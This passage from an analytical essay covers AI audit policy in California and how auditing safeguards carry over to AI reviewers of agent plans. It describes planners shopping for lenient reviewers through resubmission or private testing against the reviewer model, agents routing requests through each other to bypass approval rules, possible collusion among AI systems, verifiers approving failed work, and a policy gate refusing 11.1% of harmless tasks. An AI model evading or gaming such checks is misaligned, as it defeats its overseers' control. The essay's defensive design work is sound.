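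The essay also states, incorrectly, that a California bill, SB 813, failed. The bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0, and the governor approved it on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The error may come from how much the bill changed. An early version gave developers immunity from civil claims over models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The bill stalled in committee in May 2025 and returned the following January. The final version dropped the immunity but kept the plan for state-approved verifiers.

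The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) does not require any developer to have an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A verifier may accept "reasonable market rates" from the developer it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result.

That rule, like the 2008 agreement on rating fees, leaves the developer free to rehire a lenient verifier. A market rate may also be too low to pay for careful work, as it was in Gujarat.

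A companion law, AB 1405, has stricter rules on other conflicts. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the developer within the past 12 months. Sarbanes-Oxley instead restricts moves from the auditor to the client, and Brundage and colleagues would restrict moves in both directions.

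### Making an insurer bear the loss

The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. A verifier that wrongly approves a dangerous model might lose its licence or reputation, but an insurer that makes the same mistake has to pay for the damage. The insurer therefore has a direct reason to investigate carefully and to charge risky developers more.

Steam boiler inspection is a precedent. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection system, which now covers products from vehicles to medical devices. Boilers suited insurance well because there were many of them and an explosion did mostly local damage, so an insurer could learn from accidents without being bankrupted by any one of them.

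AI catastrophes would be much harder to price. Suppose one insurer puts a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 each year, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. If each policy covers $1 billion, the first insurer expects to pay $1 million a year in claims and the second expects to pay $100,000. The developer will probably choose the cheaper policy. Even if the first insurer is right, there is a 99% chance of no catastrophe in the next ten years, so the second insurer will probably look like the better judge for a long time.

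The insurer also bears only the losses its policy covers. If a catastrophe cost $50 billion and the policy paid the first $1 billion, the insurer would bear 2% of the loss and have little financial reason to care about the rest. Insurers could face many claims at once if thousands of insured businesses used the same faulty model, as happened when many of the debts behind CDOs defaulted together.

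Koivula and Tlaie support a role for insurance but recognise that the global scale of AI risks makes them difficult to insure. They also argue that insurance needs strong liability laws, since an insurer has little to fear from harm if its client can't be held liable. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI from their policies, which suggests that some insurers are reluctant to take on the risk at all.

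Compulsory insurance seems most promising for moderate losses that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. For rare catastrophes, it would replace a verifier that has weak incentives with an insurer that has better incentives but very little data.

### A common fund or a public assessor

Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is for AI companies to pay into a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that selects and pays the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. Even $10 million would cover the computing credits for 25 investigations like METR's. Assessors would have to rotate after a set period.

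Paying assessors from a central fund is close to the "platform-pays" model for ratings and to the central pool that paid auditors in the Gujarat trial. It would stop a company from punishing an assessor by withholding its fee. But an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money, and a company that disliked the results might stop contributing, which public companies cannot do with the PCAOB. The fund's assessors would also still need the companies to give them access.

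*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a similar body that would accredit assessors as well as fund them. It argues that safety claims now rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors they select, which slightly overstates the problem because the US government has its own assessor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026), so it also depends on their cooperation.

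A public assessor with legal powers would not need that cooperation, but it would need expertise. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that senior officials dismissed a new head of CAISI within days. He adds that its other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a period when powerful new models were causing concern.

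In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release its GPT-5.6 model to the public yet. Ball argued that officials would refuse every request until they had some specification of what made a model safe. Such an assessor would be strict but would not distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Ball had recently joined OpenAI, though he wrote that the views were not the company's.

### Evaluators on site and assignment by the state

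In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported.

Evaluators on site could see decisions and internal systems that they would miss from outside. Their independence would depend on who could remove them, since Enron and Goldman Sachs both removed reviewers they found inconvenient. California's governor asked experts to consider requiring embedded verifiers at frontier companies, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

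In recommendations published in November, the experts called for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters reports that they also suggested considering whether state officials, rather than AI companies, should assign evaluations to auditors. Hadfield, a leading advocate of licensed verifiers, was one of the four experts, so she has put her name to a possible answer to the main objection to such verifiers.

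Assigning auditors to AI companies would go further than US regulators did with rating agencies, for which a similar plan led only to a study. If the law also guaranteed access, assigned auditors would have less need to stay on good terms with developers. The companies would probably still pay, because the experts propose a surcharge on their audit fees. That need not be a problem if the state sets the fee and re-inspects the auditors' work, a step Gujarat left out.

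These recommendations are not law, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December 2026. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of the arrangements in this section makes assessments of AI companies more accurate. Connecticut's pilot could provide a first test if the state asked two of its verifiers to assess the same model separately, after planting faults that neither knew about.

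## Which separations carry over to the review of AI plans

An outside assessor might examine an AI company a few times a year. A business that uses AI agents may have to approve thousands of plans a year, so each check has to be cheap.

The table grades how well each separation measure transfers to plan review. A transfer is strong if the reason the measure helps with people also applies to AI systems and the measure is practical. It is partial if only some of that reason applies, and doubtful if the measure depends on something AI systems lack. The grades are inferences from the evidence on ratings, audits and AI models, because no trial appears to have compared these measures on AI plans.

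| Measure | What it becomes in plan review | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The planner cannot choose its reviewer or resubmit freely | Strong |
| Payment | Neither the reviewer's operator nor its training rewards approval for its own sake | Partial |
| Side work | The reviewer did not help draft the plan | Partial |
| Tenure | The reviewer starts without the planner's conversation or memory | Strong |
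| Re-inspection | A separate process re-derives a random sample of annotations | Strong |
| Penalty | A reviewer that was wrong loses something | Doubtful |

### Published designs

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed "open agencies" as an alternative to a single AI system that both plans and acts. In an open agency, various models propose plans, others criticise them, and specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps within a budget and schedule. In his later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, people choose the plan and competing AI systems advise them.

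Drexler wants critics to be diverse and independent, and considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection. But he leaves open how many critics a plan needs, who picks them and what happens after a rejection. He also separates roles but not abilities, so large, capable models could fill every role. If the same model were both planner and critic, it could still make the same mistakes in both roles.

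The later essay repeats an argument about collusion from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Collusion is harder among many different AI systems that have limited communication and each make a single decision without knowing the history. One objection is that much more capable systems might all gain by cooperating and find a way to do so that nobody had anticipated. Even so, different systems with different information should be less likely to make the same honest mistake.

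*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by a researcher who writes as davidad, proposes a more demanding version that separates modelling the world, planning and acting. A formal checker has to prove that the AI's behaviour stays within agreed limits. Other AI systems can speed up the proof but cannot make the checker accept a false one. The people affected then receive reports on the proposal and on what would happen without it, and decide together whether to go ahead. davidad now considers this draft largely superseded by a later programme, Safeguarded AI.

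A planner would gain little from predicting such a checker, because its plan could pass only by meeting the limits. But the proof depends on the model of the world, so if that model left out the retailer's accounting program, a plan that lost the program's entries could still pass.

Newer designs are for agents that already write code and run commands. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a planner that drafts actions, a policy gate that approves or refuses them, an executor that runs only approved actions, and an auditor that reviews the records. The gate uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgement, so its decision doesn't depend on which model proposed the action. In tests, the full system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

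Separate roles do not guarantee a competent reviewer. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the full requirements, another the power to edit the work, and a third, the verifier, the final verdict. The verifier approved 49.4% of the submissions that an automatic grader failed, ranging from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. Some verifiers simply repeated the editing agent's claim that the work was finished. The overall rate falls to 22.3% if the many runs without a verdict count as non-approvals, which is still high for a final check. These were small models, so larger ones may do better.

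### Selection: strong

A planner that can choose its reviewer can shop for a lenient one. To prevent this, a routing program could draw a reviewer at random for each plan. Randomly assigned auditors need time to learn a client's books, whereas an AI reviewer can read the documents immediately. Random assignment was one of the reforms that together made Gujarat's auditors report more truthfully. The main limit is that a random draw from ten copies of one model produces much the same reviewer each time.

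The routing program also has to be outside the agents' control. According to an industry analysis that Jing cites, people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can get around this rule by routing requests through one another.

Resubmitting a plan is another way to shop for approval. If a reviewer wrongly approves a bad plan one time in ten, as in the earlier example, five independent submissions give the plan a 41% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9⁵).

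This works only if the verdict can change between attempts, and it often does. Jing asked three language models to judge the same cases five times each, with the randomness setting at zero. Repeated runs agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

If a reviewer passes bad plans one time in ten on average, at most 41% of them can pass within five attempts when resubmitted unchanged. If half of bad plans pass one time in five and the other half never pass, the average is still one in ten, but only 34% pass within five attempts. Resubmitting an unchanged plan would be pointless if the reviewer always gave the same plan the same verdict.

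In Jing's design, an approval applies only to the exact file that will run, and the executor can use the approval only once. *L3M* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which whoever writes a program cannot also run it. These rules stop a planner from changing a plan after approval, but the planner can still ask for approval again after a rejection. The routing program could therefore keep every rejected version and count a revised plan for the same task as another attempt.

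Requiring two independent approvals would reduce a bad plan's chance of passing within five attempts from 41% to about 5%. But if each reviewer also wrongly rejects one good plan in ten, 19% of good plans would fail at the first attempt.

A planner that can run the reviewer's model could test drafts in private and submit only one that passes, as bankers did with the rating agencies' software. The submission log would then show a single attempt. This is a reason to deny the planner access to the reviewer. It is also a reason to build the reviewer on a different model from the planner's, since a planner built on the same model may predict the verdict without any access.

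Choosing the plan with the lowest estimated downtime creates the same bias as attaching the lowest of several estimates to one plan. Drexler expects models to generate many proposals, most of which go unused. With ten equally good plans instead of five estimates, the average error in the earlier example would grow from 2.3 minutes to about 3.1. So after choosing a plan for its low estimated downtime, the retailer should estimate the downtime again from scratch.

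### Payment: partial

An AI reviewer receives no fee, but the company that operates it may profit from approvals. A vendor that sells both the planner and the reviewer may lose customers if the reviewer keeps stopping their work. The team that wants the database moved also has a reason to prefer a lenient reviewer. The retailer could reduce this pressure by having its risk department choose and pay for the reviewer.

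For the model itself, the closest equivalent to a fee is the reward it receives in training. Suppose a developer gives a reviewer one point for approving a plan that succeeds, takes away four points for approving one that fails, and gives nothing for a rejection. If p is the chance that a plan fails, approval earns points on average when

(1 − p) − 4p > 0

so the reviewer learns to approve plans with less than a 20% chance of failure. Now suppose the developer notices only a quarter of the failures and counts the rest as successes. Approval then earns points when

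(1 − p) + 0.75p − 0.25 × 4p > 0

which is true for any chance of failure below 80%. Training would make the reviewer very lenient, although nobody intended this and nobody paid for it. Changing who pays would not help unless the developer also found more of the failures, so the transfer is only partial.

### Side work: partial

Some designs already forbid reviewers to approve their own work. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that AI agents use, has a governed mode in which nobody can approve a version they wrote. The component that changes a document's status enforces this rule, so a faulty app cannot bypass it. In *LoopSkill* (2026), a reviewer of a coding agent's work receives the exact finished version and can judge it but not edit it. *LoopSkill* does not claim that this makes the reviewer's judgement statistically independent.

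Written instructions alone are a weak way to keep the roles apart. Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when Kim and colleagues only told agents which roles to play, and 72 times when the operating system enforced the roles. But the share of tasks completed successfully hardly changed, so this test provides no evidence that stricter separation improved the work. The evidence that consulting harmed ordinary audits is also weak, so this separation carries over only partly, even though it is easy to arrange.

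A reviewer can also become a co-author by making suggestions. If it rejects the database move, recommends a different order of steps and then reviews the new version, it is judging its own advice, as Andersen did with the Raptors. A second reviewer that made no suggestions could give the final verdict. A second reviewer is easy to add with AI, but it would help less if both reviewers tended to miss the same problems.

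### Tenure: strong

An AI reviewer mostly avoids the auditor's trade-off between independence and knowledge of the client, because the retailer can start a new conversation and supply the same documents. Khullar and colleagues found that models often judged their own actions more leniently in the original conversation than in a new one, which is direct evidence that starting a new conversation helps.

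The reviewer could also estimate the downtime before seeing the planner's figure. A similar step did not significantly reduce bias among the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment, so the retailer should test it before relying on it.

A complete reset prevents the reviewer from recognising a plan it has already rejected four times. Drexler's conditions against collusion favour decisions made without a history of earlier ones, but controlling resubmission requires that history. The routing program could keep it and show it to the reviewer only after the reviewer has given a first verdict. The reviewer could then check whether the planner had corrected the faults it found earlier.

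### Re-inspection: strong

Suppose the retailer extends its database move to stock and customer records. The plan now has 40 annotations, of which three are too low:

| Annotation | Planner's figure | True figure | How to re-derive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that write to the order tables | 1 | 2 | Read a full week of the database's own log |
| Downtime | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | Rehearse the switch on a copy |
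| Compute budget | 40 processor-hours | 65 processor-hours | Copy a tenth of the records and scale up |

If a separate process re-derives 8 annotations at random, the chance that its sample leaves out all three faults is

(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) = 0.50

The first fraction is the chance that the sample misses one faulty annotation. The other two are the chances that it also misses the second and the third, given that it missed the earlier ones. The check therefore has about a 0.50 probability of finding at least one fault, rising to about 0.88 if it re-derives 20 annotations.

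These figures assume that re-derivation never errs. The table shows the effect of two kinds of error, each considered separately.

| Annotations re-derived | Finds a fault if re-derivation never errs | Finds a fault if it misses one in five | Flags a correct plan if it wrongly flags one annotation in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 41% | 34% |
| 20 | 88% | 79% | 64% |

Checking a larger sample finds more faults but also stops more good plans. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to report false alarms as well as detection rates once their performance has been measured, because an auditor could detect every fault by flagging everything.

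The retailer can also concentrate on the annotations that matter most. Suppose 10 of the 40 could make the plan dangerous, and all three faults are among them. Re-deriving 5 of those 10 and 3 of the other 30 would have a 0.92 probability of finding at least one fault. If the faults were among the other 30, the probability would be only 0.28. A planner that could predict the sample could therefore leave its low estimates in annotations that nobody would check. The retailer could publish its method so that outsiders can criticise it, but draw the sample only after the planner has submitted the final version.

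The method of re-derivation matters too. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks checks on coding agents from strongest to weakest: tests with a fixed answer, written rules, results from real use, another model's judgement and a person's approval. It ranks a person's approval last because it treats that approval as supervision, not a check. Kim and colleagues' 40-session study lends this some support, since people who worked with AI agents often fell into approving things quickly. The ranking still seems harsh, because a person may notice that everyone has been asking the wrong question.

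A short script can count the programs that write to the order tables from the database log, without any judgement by a model. However, Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that even a fixed check can be wrong because of faults in the data connection it shares with the AI system. If the planner's database tool returns only daytime entries, a script that uses the same tool will also miss the nightly accounting program.

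Re-inspection transfers well because it finds faults directly, whether they come from bad incentives or honest mistakes. Good evidence from audits also supports it, and computers can do much of the work cheaply.

### Penalty: doubtful

An auditor may work more carefully to avoid losing a licence, but an AI model has no licence or savings to lose. It is therefore unclear what the loss L in the deterrence condition q × L > G would be for a model. A developer can retrain or replace an AI reviewer after an error. This may improve later verdicts, but the prospect of it is unlikely to have deterred the first bad one.

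Penalties can still influence the people responsible. A contract could make the reviewer's operator pay for some of the damage from a bad approval. Ghanem and Al-Bander also want a named person, not an AI system, to sign each audit opinion and have the authority to withhold it. The same rule for plans would give the signer a reason to check them, although a person who signs hundreds a day cannot check many properly.

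Finding an error by an AI reviewer can be more useful than finding one by an auditor. Copies of the same model are likely to share the fault, so the retailer knows which other approvals to doubt. The retailer can also run a corrected reviewer on all the old plans, whereas repeating years of audits would be very expensive.

### The database move under review

With these measures in place, the review of the 40-annotation plan might go as follows:

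1. The planner submits the plan. The routing program stores the exact file and finds no earlier attempt.
2. The routing program picks a reviewer at random from several model families other than the planner's, and opens a new conversation.
3. It then draws 8 annotations to re-derive. The sample happens to include the downtime but neither of the other faults.
4. A rehearsal on a copy of the database takes 14 minutes instead of 8, so the plan fails.

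The planner could correct the downtime and resubmit, but two faults would remain. A new sample of 8 would have a 0.36 probability of including at least one of them. The retailer should therefore re-derive all 40 annotations as soon as the sample reveals one fault. A plan with three faults would then need about 24 re-derivations on average, compared with 8 for a correct plan. The full check also reveals the accounting program, and the planner adds a step to pause it during the move. The executor runs the new version only after that exact file has passed.

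About half the time, the first sample would include none of the faults, and the outcome would depend on the reviewer's reading of the plan. If the reviewer wrongly approves one bad plan in ten, independently of the sample, the plan has a 5% chance of passing at the first attempt. With five untracked attempts, the chance that it passes at least once rises to 23%.

The plan is much more likely to pass if the reviewer shares the planner's blind spots and never notices these faults. The sample is then the only protection, so the plan has a 50% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 97% chance of passing within five. If the retailer allowed only one attempt and re-derived 20 annotations, the chance of passing would fall to 12%.
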